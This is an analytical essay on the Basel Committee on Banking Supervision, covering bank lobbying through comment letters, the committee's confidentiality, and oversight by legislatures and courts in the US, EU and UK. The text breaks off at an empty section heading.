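GAO did not sort the letters by type of author, but other research gives a fair idea of who writes them. In *The Interest Ecology of Financial Regulation* (2016), Stefano Pagliari and Kevin Young examined responses to many financial consultations and found a narrower range of groups than in other policy areas, with the financial industry responding far more than any other group. Companies outside finance also write when a rule would raise their borrowing costs, and they often side with the banks. Consumer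 groups and trade unions seldom take part. One exception is Finance Watch, a Brussels group that began in 2011 after members of the European Parliament called for a counterweight to the bank lobby.

A large bank may save hundreds of millions of euros if a percentage in a rule changes, so it has more reason to write than a depositor, who gains a slightly lower chance of a crisis at some unknown date. A useful letter also requires data. Someone who wants to argue that a charge for operational risk is too low needs to know how much banks have lost to fraud and lawsuits, and banks have the best records of those losses.

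The Fed also invited the largest US banks to five meetings between February 2015 and June 2016, to hear their views, encourage them to write letters and ask for supporting data. The Comptroller's office held more than 20 meetings with banks or trade associations between 2016 and 2019, at their request. GAO identified another five that the Basel Committee organised with the industry. The meetings GAO describes were with banks and their associations, so they gave the best-represented group a second chance to be heard, though regulators do have good reasons to talk to the firms that will have to apply a rule.

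The drafts did change after consultation, usually in the banks' favour:

| Rule | Draft | Final standard | Effect on banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for loans to sound listed companies, in countries that do not use credit ratings | 75% (2015) | 65% | Easier |
| Highest operational-risk rate on a bank's income measure | 29% (2016) | 18% | Easier |
| Correlation that a trading model's predictions must exceed to avoid extra capital | 0.825 (2018) | 0.80 | Easier |
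| Operational-risk relief for banks that live mainly on fees | Included (2016) | Dropped | Harder |

The second change was the largest. It cut the capital a very large bank needs for each extra €100 million on the income measure from €29 million in the draft to €18 million in the final standard, before any adjustment for past losses. The lowest rate, the only one that applies to small banks, rose from 11% to 12%.

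The letters may not have caused all of this. Fed officials told GAO that the committee chose 65% for company loans because it came closer to the result in countries that use credit ratings. The link is clearer for credit ratings themselves, which the committee removed from the standardised approach in its 2014 draft and put back largely because of the comments.

One change never went out for comment at all. The factor for past operational losses depends on the ratio of a bank's loss measure to its income-based charge. The 2016 draft used this formula:

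factor = ln(e − 1 + ratio)

The final standard raises the ratio to the power of 0.8 first:

factor = ln(e − 1 + ratio^0.8)

For a bank with a ratio of 2, the exponent of 0.8 lowers the factor from about 1.31 to 1.24, so past losses add 24% to the bank's capital requirement instead of 31%. The consultation paper did not include the exponent, so the public first saw it in the final standard.

### Have the banks captured the committee?

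Critics often claim that the big banks have captured the Basel Committee, meaning that it serves the banks instead of protecting the public from them. Most of the argument is about Basel II, which first let banks use their own models to set the capital they needed against ordinary loans.

Ranjit Lall argued in *From Failure to Failure* (2012) that large international banks had captured the committee. He compared what the Institute of International Finance, a worldwide association of large financial firms, asked for with what the committee's successive drafts contained. The first draft, in June 1999, relied mainly on ratings from outside agencies and mentioned that some sophisticated banks might use their own internal ratings. By the second draft, in January 2001, internal ratings were central to the system. Lall argued that timing explains much of this. The large international banks had close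 contacts with the committee and reached it while the agenda was still open. Smaller banks and those in developing countries organised later, when they could change only details.

The results fit his account. In 2004 and 2005 US regulators asked 26 institutions to calculate how much capital Basel II would require them to hold. Their total minimum capital would have fallen by 15.5%, and half of them would have had a drop of 26% or more. This alarmed the regulators enough that they added their own safeguards before letting any American bank use the new rules.

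Kevin Young disagreed in *Transnational Regulatory Capture?*, published in the same journal in the same year. He used archival documents and interviews with regulators and lobbyists to follow the industry's demands through the negotiations. He found that banks had plenty of access but often failed to get what they wanted. He concluded that other scholars had overstated the case for capture.

Several episodes from those years support him. Banks wanted to use full portfolio models, which would have given them credit for spreading their loans across borrowers and industries. The committee decided in 1999 that such models were not reliable enough and never accepted them for this purpose. Banks also opposed any fixed charge for operational risk. The committee imposed one anyway, although in 2001 it cut the target from 20% of minimum capital to 12%.

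Lall's comparison shows that the outcome matched the banks' wishes, but not that lobbying produced it. Many supervisors believed in the late 1990s that banks' models measured risk better than crude official weights, and might have allowed their use without any lobbying. Young's method better separates influence from agreement because it follows a demand from the letter to the decision. But it can miss influence that came before the first draft, which is when Lall says it mattered. A count of wins and losses can also mislead, because banks that won on internal ratings and lost on ten smaller points may still have gained overall.

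The final Basel III standards don't look like the work of a captured committee. They abolished internal models for operational risk and for banks' holdings of shares, and limited them for loans to large companies, even though large banks had spent years and a great deal of money on those models. Within this tougher design, most of the changes in the table above still favoured banks. The banks' influence therefore seems narrower than capture: the committee can defy them on the structure of a standard, especially after a crisis, but nearly all the well-informed pressure on the numbers comes from the banks.

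Better evidence on what influenced the negotiators would have to include their positions before and after they heard from the banks. GAO collected some of this evidence for the United States, but the public can't read it.

### What the committee keeps confidential

GAO gave congressional leaders on banking policy its full report in December 2024 and published a reduced version in March 2025. Before publication, the Fed, the Comptroller's office and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation decided that some statements were "controlled unclassified information", a government label for material that is restricted but not secret. GAO therefore cut what the American members had wanted on each reform, what they did to get it, and how they responded to comments and impact studies. The public version repeats for one standard after another that the Americans "played an active role" and gives little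 beyond their general aims. The negotiations had ended in January 2019, almost six years before the agencies decided to restrict the material.

The chairman of the House Financial Services Committee then asked GAO to look at the secrecy itself. GAO's second report, from January 2026, describes two main sets of rules. The first is the Basel Committee's Organizational Regulations, which it adopted in 2013 and revised in 2018. They require members to keep discussions confidential, along with the internal papers and analyses behind them, but officials do not sign anything. The second set covers the bank data in impact studies. Each participant signs an agreement not to take the data out of the Bank for International Settlements, even electronically, or use it for their own agency's purposes. A separate agreement with similar protections covers assessments of members' rules.

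The committee has no formal penalties for a breach of confidentiality. American officials thought it could cut off a member's access to its document system or, as a last resort, expel the member by consensus, but they knew of no breach by US staff. Sanctions at home are stronger, because an agency can discipline an employee who leaks and some disclosures are crimes.

The rules do not necessarily keep the papers from legislators. All three US agencies told GAO that they would respond to a formal request from a congressional committee with authority over them. Members of the public have to rely on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records but allows the agency to withhold some kinds. Hardly anyone has tried. From 2019 to 2024 the three agencies received more than 16,000 requests on all subjects, and three of them concerned the Basel Committee:

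| Agency | What the request sought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fed | Information on the Basel III standards | Withheld |
| Fed | Information on the committee's climate task force | Withheld |
| FDIC | Data for studying the effects of Basel I | Released |

The Fed found relevant documents in both cases but withheld them as confidential financial information and as internal discussion that preceded a decision. The one successful request was for data about a 1988 accord. Officials at the Comptroller's office, which received no requests, suggested that consultation and contact with the industry might explain the low numbers. That may well be true of banks, which have other ways to get information, but it does not explain why journalists, academics and campaigners so rarely ask. They may expect a refusal, or may not know which documents exist.

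GAO also found a gap in how the agencies kept records. The Fed and the FDIC told their staff to keep notes and papers from Basel meetings, but the Comptroller's office counted such documents as official records only once staff used them to write a domestic rule, which can take a long time. The US agencies did not propose rules based on the final Basel III standards until 2023, and they still had no final rule when GAO reported. Until staff used them, a negotiator's notes from 2015 had no clear protection, and a court or congressional investigator might have found that they no longer existed.

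The Comptroller's office agreed to fix this and issued guidance in May 2026, and GAO has closed its recommendation. Staff must now keep any document that they share internally, that records the agency's contributions or that informs its work. If they are unsure whether a document is a record, they must treat it as one. The guidance also covers other international committees. It improves the chances of a later investigation but does not require the agency to publish anything.

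### Summaries without speakers

The committee publishes a short press release after each meeting. In 2026 it met online in February, in Basel in May and in Indonesia in September. The May release is about two pages long and covers the economic outlook, computer failures at banks, cryptoassets, liquidity (a bank's ability to meet withdrawals), the scoring of the largest banks and extreme weather. Each section records what members discussed or agreed, often with a promise of an update later in the year.

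The release names no speakers except the two chairs, who are identified in a closing note. Erik Thedéen of Sweden's central bank chairs the committee, and Tiff Macklem of the Bank of Canada chairs the group of governors and heads of supervision. The release does not list who attended, attribute views to any country, mention any disagreement or describe the options that members rejected.

This year's review of the Basel Committee's cryptoasset standard shows how little outsiders can learn about the committee's discussions. The standard gives the riskiest cryptoassets a weight of 1,250%, so with an 8% capital requirement, a bank must fund the entire holding with capital (1,250% × 8% = 100%). The members discussed the review's progress in February (BIS, *Basel Committee discusses recent market developments and targeted review of cryptoasset standard*, 2026). In May they "took note of the progress".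 In September they continued the review and announced no specific changes, according to a Portuguese business newspaper (Alves, *Comité de Basileia reforça vigilância sobre inteligência artificial e risco das criptomoedas*, 2026). Someone who followed all three meetings would know that the review was going on but not which members wanted to lower the weight, or why.

More concretely, Alves reported from the September meeting that the committee would check whether its categories of operational loss suit cyberattacks and the use of AI. It also planned a standard by the end of the year that would require banks to publish their risk figures in a machine-readable form, since many now publish only PDFs. The standard would make banks' figures easier for outsiders to use, but the committee discloses almost nothing about its own debates.

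These releases usefully list decisions, but they are not minutes. Many of the same central banks publish much more about their interest-rate meetings. The Fed's rate-setting committee releases minutes after three weeks, names anyone who voted against the decision and publishes full transcripts after about five years. Its decisions move markets within seconds, so sensitivity alone cannot explain why the Basel Committee publishes less.

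### The case for closed talks

American officials gave GAO three reasons for the Basel Committee's confidentiality. They said it lets members speak openly about their agencies' positions and keeps the public from mistaking an idea under discussion for a decision. Banks might also stop volunteering data if the committee could not protect it, and the committee would then have to set standards without that data.

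The last of these arguments is persuasive but limited, because the committee can keep a bank's loan data private and still publish which countries favoured a higher or lower floor. The argument about undecided positions applies during a negotiation but is much weaker once the standard is final. The remaining argument is that privacy lets members speak candidly, which gives them room to compromise.

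David Stasavage formalized this argument in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004) with a mathematical model of bargaining. In the model, a negotiator knows more than the public at home, and the public is unsure whether the negotiator shares its aims. Suppose a supervisor has seen confidential data showing that a compromise would serve the country well, while people at home still want a hard line. If the talks are open, accepting the compromise looks like disloyalty, so the supervisor has a reason to hold out, even when that prevents a good deal. If the talks are closed, the public sees only the result and cannot tell who gave way, so the supervisor can accept the compromise without seeming disloyal.

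The same privacy also protects a negotiator who really is disloyal, such as one who gives way to please a future employer. In Stasavage's model, closed talks work well when the public has good reason to trust its negotiators, and open talks become more attractive as that trust falls. The case for closed talks is therefore much weaker if Lall is right about capture than if Young is.

The model also assumes that the public is watching, but in Basel it is mostly banks that follow the Committee's work closely. If negotiations were open, supervisors might posture for their own banks and defend national champions even more stubbornly. This is a serious argument for privacy. But banks already learn a good deal from meeting officials, so the present rules keep out researchers, journalists and small countries more effectively than they keep out lobbyists.

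The best evidence on how publicity affects such discussions comes from the Fed. Its rate-setters had long assumed that nobody kept a full record of what they said. In 1993 they learned that transcripts existed, and the Fed soon agreed to publish them after a delay. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), by Ellen Meade and Stasavage, compared the meetings before and after and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) used software to analyse the language of the same transcripts. They found that less experienced members came better prepared, covering more topics and citing more figures, but also engaged less in debate. On balance, they thought the better preparation mattered more.

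Members of a rate-setting committee work for one country and can settle a disagreement by voting, whereas a Basel negotiator may need to give way on one standard to win on another. Negotiators might make fewer concessions if they expected them to be published, even after a delay, because they will meet the same colleagues again. Still, the Fed's experience suggests that delayed publication makes discussion somewhat stiffer without making it useless.

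Releasing members' positions five years after a standard became final would be less disruptive than opening the meetings, because the negotiation would already be over. Researchers could still check whether a country changed its position after meeting its banks. Under a five-year rule, every American position on the final Basel III standards would have been public by January 2024, eleven months before GAO finished the report from which the agencies removed those positions. Some members of Congress have proposed bills that would force earlier disclosure.

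## Can parliaments control what their regulators agree to?

The European Parliament voted on the output floor more than six years after the governors and heads of supervision had agreed on it. Members could still soften the text, and did, but any change meant departing from a deal among 28 jurisdictions.

Most legislatures can reject or rewrite a Basel standard at home, but they cannot renegotiate the international agreement behind it. If a country's supervisors accepted a strict rule on trading risk in return for a higher capital floor, and their parliament then removes the trading rule, other members may drop the floor. Legislators rarely know about such trades because the talks are confidential, so they can't easily tell which clauses other members' support depends on. Their own regulators know, but have a reason to call every clause essential.

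A legislature can try to influence an agreement before regulators reach it. Before the talks, it can pass a law that sets the regulators' aims or rules out certain results. During the talks, it can demand reports. Afterwards, it can only accept, amend or reject the implementing law.

For trade agreements, the US Congress has used all of these controls together. Under a 2015 law that lapsed in 2021, Congress set negotiating objectives and required 90 days' notice before talks began and publication of the text 60 days before signature. In return it promised a yes-or-no vote, so foreign governments knew that it would not amend the deal. Congress has no such arrangement for international agreements on bank capital.

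### The American mandate

No US statute expressly authorises the bank regulators to join the Basel Committee. Bisanz and Taft's *US Participation in the Basel Committee and the Issue of Transparency* finds only an implicit basis in the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983. In that Act, Congress encouraged the regulators to consult supervisors abroad and gave the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) equal representation with the other US agencies on the committee. Granting equal representation makes sense only if the agencies were allowed to be members.

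Critics overstate this gap. Bashur (2023), a witness from the campaign group Americans for Tax Reform, told Congress that federal law does not authorize regulators to meet international bodies first and start the domestic rulemaking afterwards. Under the 1983 Act, however, regulators are plainly expected to talk to foreign supervisors, though the Act contains almost nothing about what they may agree to. As the Congressional Research Service explains, Congress generally sets broad goals for financial regulation, such as higher capital, and leaves the detailed standards to the agencies. Much of the power lies in those details, so American negotiators arrive in Basel with few instructions from Congress.

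The American regulators on the Basel Committee have also faced few constraints from the president. Neither the Treasury nor the State Department belongs to the committee, although the 1983 Act requires the Treasury secretary to press other countries for strong capital rules. Bisanz and Taft quote a 2006 article by the law professors Michael Barr and Geoffrey Miller, who noted that the Fed leads the American side but does not represent the president, and that "Congressional oversight through hearings is a rather weak form of control". Barr later became the Fed's vice chair for supervision, and his support for the 2023 proposal to adopt the final Basel III standards made him a target of such hearings.

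According to Bisanz and Taft, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made a similar complaint in April 2025, telling the American Bankers Association that the United States was outsourcing its policy to international organisations with little public rationale or analysis. Two months earlier President Trump had ordered independent agencies, including the Fed in its role as a bank regulator, to submit important regulations for White House review. The order gives the president, but not Congress, more control over how international standards become rules for American banks.

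### Three hearings

The House Financial Services Committee and its banking subcommittee held three hearings on the subject within a year. The subcommittee held the first, *The Tangled Web of Global Governance*, in November 2023. At the second, *Importing Global Governance*, the full committee questioned senior staff from the Fed, the FDIC and the Comptroller's office in March 2024.

The committee's Republican chairman, Patrick McHenry, asked about a decision of May 2022. He said the Basel Committee had cut the extra capital required of the largest European banks by half a percentage point without consulting the public, although its charter requires consultation on all standards. For a bank with €600 billion of risk-weighted assets, half a point is €3 billion. Michael Gibson, the Fed's director of supervision, who attended Basel meetings, knew of the change but could not remember whether the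 Basel Committee had consulted on it. He said that in such cases he would brief the Fed's vice chair and then give the Fed's input, but neither man said what that input was.

McHenry compared this with trade talks, in which Congress knows who is negotiating and gets reports. Bill Foster, a Democrat, replied that US regulators are not obliged to adopt an international standard and must follow the same legal procedure for a Basel-inspired rule as for any other.

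In a memo to members for the September hearing, staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2024) complained that neither the regulators nor the international bodies had been open enough about decisions that affect American banks. The three witnesses were Christina Parajon Skinner, Paul Kupiec of the American Enterprise Institute and Elizabeth Jacobs of E3G, a climate policy think tank. None worked for an agency with a seat in Basel, so the subcommittee could not ask them what the agencies had argued for there.

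Skinner told the subcommittee that Congress can do little beyond calling the agencies to testify, which gives it an incomplete picture. Congress cannot threaten the budgets of the Basel Committee or the Financial Stability Board, because the Bank for International Settlements funds both. Congress defines a domestic agency's job by statute, but it does not set the remit of either body. After 2008 the Basel Committee widened its own aims to include global financial stability, a term with no agreed meaning.

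Jacobs, who had spent more than 30 years at the US securities regulator, said it was "simply incorrect" that other countries use these bodies to impose standards on the United States. She argued that American officials had often led the work and that international bodies consult the public much as US agencies do. She added that no standard takes effect in the United States until an agency has made a rule.

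Jacobs is right about the law, but her argument doesn't deal with the timing, since the American rule comes after the bargain.

None of the hearings led to a new law, though they may have had some indirect effect. In January 2025 the Fed left the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks that works on climate risk and was often criticized at the hearings. But it left three days before President Trump took office, so the election is a more likely cause than the hearings.

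### Two reporting bills

In 2023 and 2024, members of the previous US Congress introduced at least six bills to make regulators disclose more about their work in Basel, but none became law. Two bills in the present Congress have the same purpose. Senator John Kennedy introduced the *Transparency in Banking Act* (S.940) in March 2025, and Representative Barry Loudermilk introduced the *American FIRST Act of 2025* (H.R. 6550) that December.

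| | S.940 | H.R. 6550 |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies covered | The Basel Committee | The Basel Committee, the Financial Stability Board and similar groups, but no treaty organisations |
| Who reports | The Fed, the New York Fed, the Comptroller and the FDIC jointly, in consultation with the Treasury | The Fed, the Comptroller and the FDIC, each in its own annual report |
| When | By 31 January each year, and within 30 days of any significant change of plan | Once a year, about the period just ended |
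| US positions | Goals for meetings and options likely to come up; after a change of plan, the position of each US representative | Positions taken, with reasons, objectives and potential impacts |
| Other countries' positions | Yes, after a change of plan | No |
| Domestic rules that follow | The legal authority for them | An economic analysis and a justification of their costs |
| Testimony | The Fed's chair and vice chair for supervision, annually | The Fed's vice chair for supervision, twice a year |

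H.R. 6550 would make public each year the kind of information that the agencies had the Government Accountability Office remove from its report. S.940 goes further in one respect, because it would require the agencies to give Congress a public record of the positions that committee members took, apparently including foreign members, after a significant change of plan. The committee's confidentiality rules forbid this, so foreign supervisors would probably say less in front of the Americans, which the bill's drafters may not have considered. Neither bill would give Congress a vote on what the regulators agree to.

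The Senate referred S.940 to the banking committee on the day Kennedy introduced it. In April 2026, GovInfo (2025), the government's publishing service, still listed the referral as the bill's latest action.

H.R. 6550 got further. The House Financial Services Committee approved an amended version in December 2025 with 29 votes in favour, according to POPVOX's *American FIRST Act of 2025* (2025), a legislative information page. The bill was evidently more divisive than another that the committee approved by 50 votes to none. The committee sent its report to the full House on 25 February 2026, and the tracking site Congress Docket showed no further action as of June.

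In January 2026 Republicans on the committee also introduced the bill's reporting duty as section 404 of a large package of banking measures, the *Main Street Capital Access Act* (2026). The version that went to the House floor, the House Rules Committee's *Text of H.R. 6955, the Main Street Capital Access Act* (2026), omits that section. Nobody seems to have fought for it. The House Rules Committee's page on the procedure for the bill, *Main Street Capital Access Act* (2026), lists five proposed amendments, none of which would have restored the section. The House passed the package on 21 July by 270 votes to 155, as Ripon Advance's *House advances Barr and Hill's Main Street Capital Access Act to Senate* (2026) reported. In a statement that day, Rep. Barry Loudermilk celebrated two of his other provisions but did not mention the reporting duty.

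The package needs 60 votes in the Senate (Williams 2026, *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate*). Even if it passed, it would not create the reporting duty unless senators restored that duty to the text. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will lapse.

### Room to negotiate

Some people who share the sponsors' worries about regulators think such bills require the wrong things. Thomas Hoenig, a former vice chairman of the FDIC, commented on one of the 2023 bills in the Mercatus Center's *Response to Representative Andy Barr and Representative Maxine Waters*. He expected the bill to produce hundreds of pages of detail in which Congress might miss the important points. He proposed that the agencies instead report only what they had agreed to and why, and explain any agreed rule to Congress before implementing it. These reports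 would be easier to read, but Congress would receive them only after the agencies had made the agreement.

The more serious objection is that reports during the talks weaken the negotiators. The political scientist Robert Putnam's 1988 article on "two-level games" helps show when this is true. In his account, a negotiator bargains abroad and at home at the same time, and can conclude only a deal that domestic audiences on both sides will accept.

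Suppose American supervisors would accept any output floor of 70% or more, and European supervisors any floor up to 75%. They can then settle anywhere from 70% to 75%. If the European Parliament has publicly ruled out anything above 72%, the Europeans can credibly refuse to go higher, and the result falls between 70% and 72%. If the Parliament's limit is 69%, the two sides can't reach a deal, because the Americans won't go below 70%.

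A public limit can help a country's negotiators, provided it leaves some overlap with what others will accept. A report that reveals how far they would privately go can hurt them, because the other side learns where to push. S.940 runs this risk because it calls for goals and options in advance. H.R. 6550 looks safer because its reports cover the past year, but talks on the output floor lasted three years, so two reports could have appeared while the floor's level was still being negotiated. Congress could avoid most of the problem by delaying disclosure of positions until the standard is final.

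A contributor to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), the magazine of the American Bankers Association, argued that US regulators should publish a notice and invite comments before they enter international negotiations. Small lenders and companies outside finance seldom follow the Basel Committee but might notice a domestic announcement. The idea is sensible, though banks would presumably write most of these early comments too. The process would also give Congress no more power than anyone else who comments.

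### The insurance precedent

Congress has already tried a measure similar to H.R. 6550 in insurance. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) was writing a global capital standard for large insurance groups. Many American insurers and state regulators thought the standard suited European firms better. In May 2018 Congress included a section on the talks over the standard in a banking law, the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act.

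It required the Treasury and the Fed to report and testify each year on the issues under discussion and the positions they had taken. They also had to press for more public access to the association's meetings and seek common positions with the state regulators, who supervise most insurance in the United States. Before agreeing to a final capital standard, the Fed and the Treasury's insurance office had to study its effects on American consumers and markets.

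Representatives of the Treasury, the Fed and the state regulators testified before the Senate banking committee in September 2019, two months before the IAIS settled the terms of a five-year trial of the standard. When the IAIS adopted the final version in December 2024, it accepted an American alternative as a basis for producing comparable results. This method adds up the capital requirements that already apply to each company in a group, so American regulators did not have to impose the European-style calculation.

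That is a good result for the United States, but the reporting duties had little to do with it. American regulators had won an opening for their method at a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in November 2017, six months before the law passed. The duties may have helped keep them to that position, and the one about state regulators probably mattered most, because those regulators would have to apply the standard. The law did little to improve access. The association had stopped admitting industry observers to its meetings in 2015, and it did not bring the old system back.

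### What the European Parliament can change

The European Parliament has asked for a role before and during talks as well. In April 2016 it adopted a resolution calling for clearer European representation in international financial bodies, more openness about lobbying and a formal "financial dialogue", in which it would help to set guidelines for the EU's representatives before major negotiations. The dialogue would have required an agreement with the other EU institutions, and none followed. The resolution had no legal force, so the Parliament, like the Basel Committee, had to rely on persuasion.

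William Coen, then the Basel Committee's secretary general, spoke to the European Parliament's economic committee in October 2016. The next month the Parliament passed a resolution on the final Basel III talks, urging negotiators not to raise overall capital requirements significantly. The governors and heads of supervision had announced much the same aim in January, so the resolution may have strengthened the European negotiators' bargaining position without changing their instructions.

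The Parliament has far more power over the implementing law, which needs its approval as well as that of the member governments. It used this power when the EU adopted the first Basel III package in 2013. Basel III had added a buffer of 2.5 percentage points to the 8% minimum capital requirement, for a total of 10.5%. Members of the Parliament worried that small companies would lose credit, and they secured a discount that multiplies the risk weight on loans to these companies by 0.7619. This is 8 divided by 10.5, so the discount cancels the effect of the buffer. On a loan of €1 million with a weight of 100%, a bank needs €80,000 of capital with the discount and €105,000 without it.

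The Basel Committee's assessors criticised this discount in 2014, and it is still in force. The Parliament used the same law to go beyond Basel, insisting on a cap on bankers' bonuses, normally 100% of salary, over the British government's objections.

The European Parliament has less power when the law lets the Commission fill in or change details later, as with the postponed rules on trading risk. It can block such a measure within a fixed period but cannot amend it.

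### What Westminster kept

Before Brexit, British members of the European Parliament could vote on bank capital rules, and British ministers negotiated them. The UK Parliament could have taken over that role afterwards, but gave most of it to the Prudential Regulation Authority. The Financial Services Act 2021 let the regulator write the rules for the final Basel III standards, and the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 set up the general process for replacing inherited EU law with regulators' rules. Parliament can block the secondary legislation that ministers need to repeal the old provisions, but it does not vote on the rules that replace them. The regulators abolished the bonus cap in this way in October 2023.

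Parliament kept the power to set the regulator's objectives and to question its leaders. The 2023 Act requires financial regulators to notify the relevant parliamentary committees when they consult on new rules, and to reply in writing if a committee responds. The House of Lords created a committee for this work in 2024, alongside the Commons Treasury Committee.

In 2022 the Prudential Regulation Authority proposed to abolish the discount on capital requirements for small-business loans because Basel has no equivalent. The Treasury Committee objected in a 2024 report on lending to small firms. That September the regulator kept its plan to remove the discount from the risk weights, but promised to reduce a separate requirement that it sets for each bank, so that total capital for these loans would not rise as a result. Banks and business groups had lobbied for the same thing, so the committee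 was not solely responsible for the concession. But the episode suggests that a committee without a vote can influence a regulator when it has powerful allies.

### Laws that changed the standard itself

The European discount changed the rules in one jurisdiction but not the Basel text. To change the text, a legislature has to act before regulators agree on it, and Congress has done so at least once, largely unintentionally. In the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, it ordered federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations, because rating agencies had given high grades to mortgage securities that failed in the crisis. American negotiators could not then promise to implement a standard that depended on ratings, so the final Basel III standards include a separate method that does not use them.

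The 1983 Act had a larger effect. Congress passed it during the Latin American debt crisis, together with an increase in funding for the International Monetary Fund. The Act directed regulators to make American banks hold adequate capital. The banks complained that foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones, could hold less, so the Fed sought a common minimum. In January 1987 it agreed a joint proposal with the Bank of England and used it to press the other members of the Basel Committee, who accepted the Basel I accord the next year. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in a 1998 article that pressure from Congress explains the American push for the accord better than a shared concern for financial stability does.

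No hearing or reporting duty has had a comparable effect on a Basel standard. But a mandate can apply too broadly. The law still bars US regulators from using credit ratings in capital rules, even for loans where a rating would be the best available measure of risk, and only Congress can change it.

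## Can a court or any outside body review a standard?

A court cannot strike down a Basel standard. The Basel Committee has no legal personality, so it cannot be sued. Its decisions also have no legal force, and a court can annul only a decision that changes somebody's rights or duties.

A claimant might instead try to sue the Bank for International Settlements, which has legal personality and provides the committee's secretariat. But a 1987 agreement with Switzerland makes the bank immune from legal proceedings there, apart from narrow exceptions such as disputes with its own banking customers. The agreement also protects its archives, so a Swiss court could not order it to hand over the committee's papers. The bank could also fairly argue that it hosts the committee but does not decide what goes into the standards. The officials who do decide work for national agencies, and foreign courts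 generally refuse to judge those agencies' official acts.

Mengie and Arcuri (2019), in *The Global Financial Regulatory System and the Rule of Law*, treat this as a failure of the rule of law, which they judge by whether a rule's makers are accountable and let others take part, not by whether the rule is good. No treaty defines the Basel Committee's functions, so in their view it is hard even to tell who is accountable to whom. One reply is that a standard becomes law only through national procedures, which courts supervise. How well this answers the objection depends on who can use those procedures.

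### A bank, a borrower and a state outside the committee

If the Basel Committee raised the risk weight on loans to small companies from 85% to 100%, the capital needed for a €1 million loan under an 8% requirement would rise from €68,000 to €80,000.

A bank that makes many such loans has the best chance of contesting the new risk weight. It can write to the committee during the public consultation, which normally lasts 90 days under the Basel Committee's *Charter*. If its own regulator then adopts the weight, the bank can challenge that rule in a national court, and it can afford the lawyers to do so.

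The change affects a small company only through the price of its loan. If capital costs the bank 8 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the extra €12,000 adds €960 a year, or about 0.1% of the loan. No single company would go to court over that, even if all borrowers together pay a great deal. A company that did sue would also have to show that the rule caused the higher price, and the bank might have had other reasons to charge more.

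A state outside the committee, such as Kenya, might fear that a Basel standard will lead foreign banks to lend less to its small companies. It can raise this concern with the committee's outreach group. But the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and a country that applies a Basel standard to its own banks breaches no obligation to Kenya. The World Trade Organization's rules on financial services offer little help, because they let members take measures for prudential reasons. Kenya can decline to adopt the standard, but that would not affect the foreign banks.

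Of the three, therefore, only the bank has a practical legal remedy, and it belongs to the group that already writes most of the comment letters.

### Challenging an American capital rule

In the United States, the remedy is to sue the agency that turned the standard into a rule. Even after a public notice and comment period, a court can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious". Judges check whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence, gave sensible reasons and admitted any change of policy, not whether they would have chosen the same requirement themselves. The agency can cite an agreement in Basel as one of its reasons, but that probably would not be enough on its own.

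The committee's secrecy can make such a rule harder to defend. An agency that chose a percentage because of the committee's impact studies may be unable to show the public its evidence, since the banks' data must stay in Basel. In September 2023, several American bank associations made the related argument that the proposal to adopt the final Basel III standards relied on data the public had not seen. The next month the regulators extended the comment period and the Fed began to collect more data from banks. The regulators never finalised that version, so no court ruled on the argument, but the threat of a lawsuit may have had some effect.

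Courts have been more reluctant to judge the level of capital itself. In 1983 a federal appeals court overturned part of an order requiring the First National Bank of Bellaire, in Texas, to hold more capital, because the Comptroller of the Currency had too little evidence for it. Congress responded later that year with the International Lending Supervision Act, which let regulators set minimum capital at whatever level they considered necessary. In a 1991 case about a bank in Coushatta, Louisiana, the same court held that it could no longer review such orders.

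Those cases concerned orders to single banks, and a general rule still has to go through notice and comment. But the statute gives a judge little basis for deciding whether an output floor of 72.5% is too high. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law changes little here, because the 1983 Act fairly clearly leaves the level to the regulators.

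### What the EU's top court has said about guidance

The Court of Justice of the European Union has been willing to review non-binding documents. Its two leading judgments, both from 2021, concern the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes guidelines and recommendations for national bank supervisors. The judgments give the court no power over the Basel Committee.

*BT v Balgarska Narodna Banka* began with the failure of Bulgaria's Corporate Commercial Bank in 2014. The central bank put it under special supervision and stopped it paying out deposits. The EBA's *Recommendation to the Bulgarian National Bank and the Bulgarian Deposit Insurance Fund* (2014) urged the authorities to give depositors access to their insured money by 21 October. Under EU law, deposit insurance pays out after an official finding that deposits are unavailable, and the EBA treated the central bank's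 decision as such a finding.

A depositor later sued the central bank for damages. The Court of Justice ruled that the Bulgarian court had to take the recommendation into consideration, and that people harmed by a breach of EU law could rely on it even though it was not addressed to them (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Case C-501/18 / Judgment*, 2021). But the Court also declared the recommendation partly invalid, because stopping payments was not the same as finding the deposits unavailable.

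The other case came from the French Banking Federation, which objected to EBA guidelines on how banks design and sell products to consumers. In *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021), the CJEU held that nobody could ask it directly to annul the guidelines, because the EU treaty allows this only for acts meant to have binding effects. But the French supervisor had published a notice that it would comply with the guidelines. The federation could challenge that notice in a French court, which could then ask the CJEU whether the guidelines were valid.

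The court's reasons would apply to soft law almost anywhere. It accepted that guidelines only exhort and persuade, but noted that they can lead supervisors to press banks to change their practices significantly. It reasoned that letting the EBA issue guidelines on any subject would upset the division of powers that EU lawmakers had set. The court therefore said that review should be strict, but it upheld the guidelines. In the CJEU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-911/19* (2021), its adviser Michal Bobek had recommended that the court declare them invalid.

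National courts can still prevent this review by not referring a case to the Court of Justice. The federation later brought another case against EBA guidelines, and France's Council of State did not refer it, as Quelhas recounts in *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review*.

EU courts can review a Basel text only when an EU body adopts or repeats it, as the European Banking Authority (EBA) did in its guidelines on banks' interest-rate risk. Even then, the court would decide whether the EBA had stayed within its powers under EU law. It could not review the Basel Committee in the same way, because the Committee is not an EU body and no statute limits what it may write.

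### The insurers on the global list

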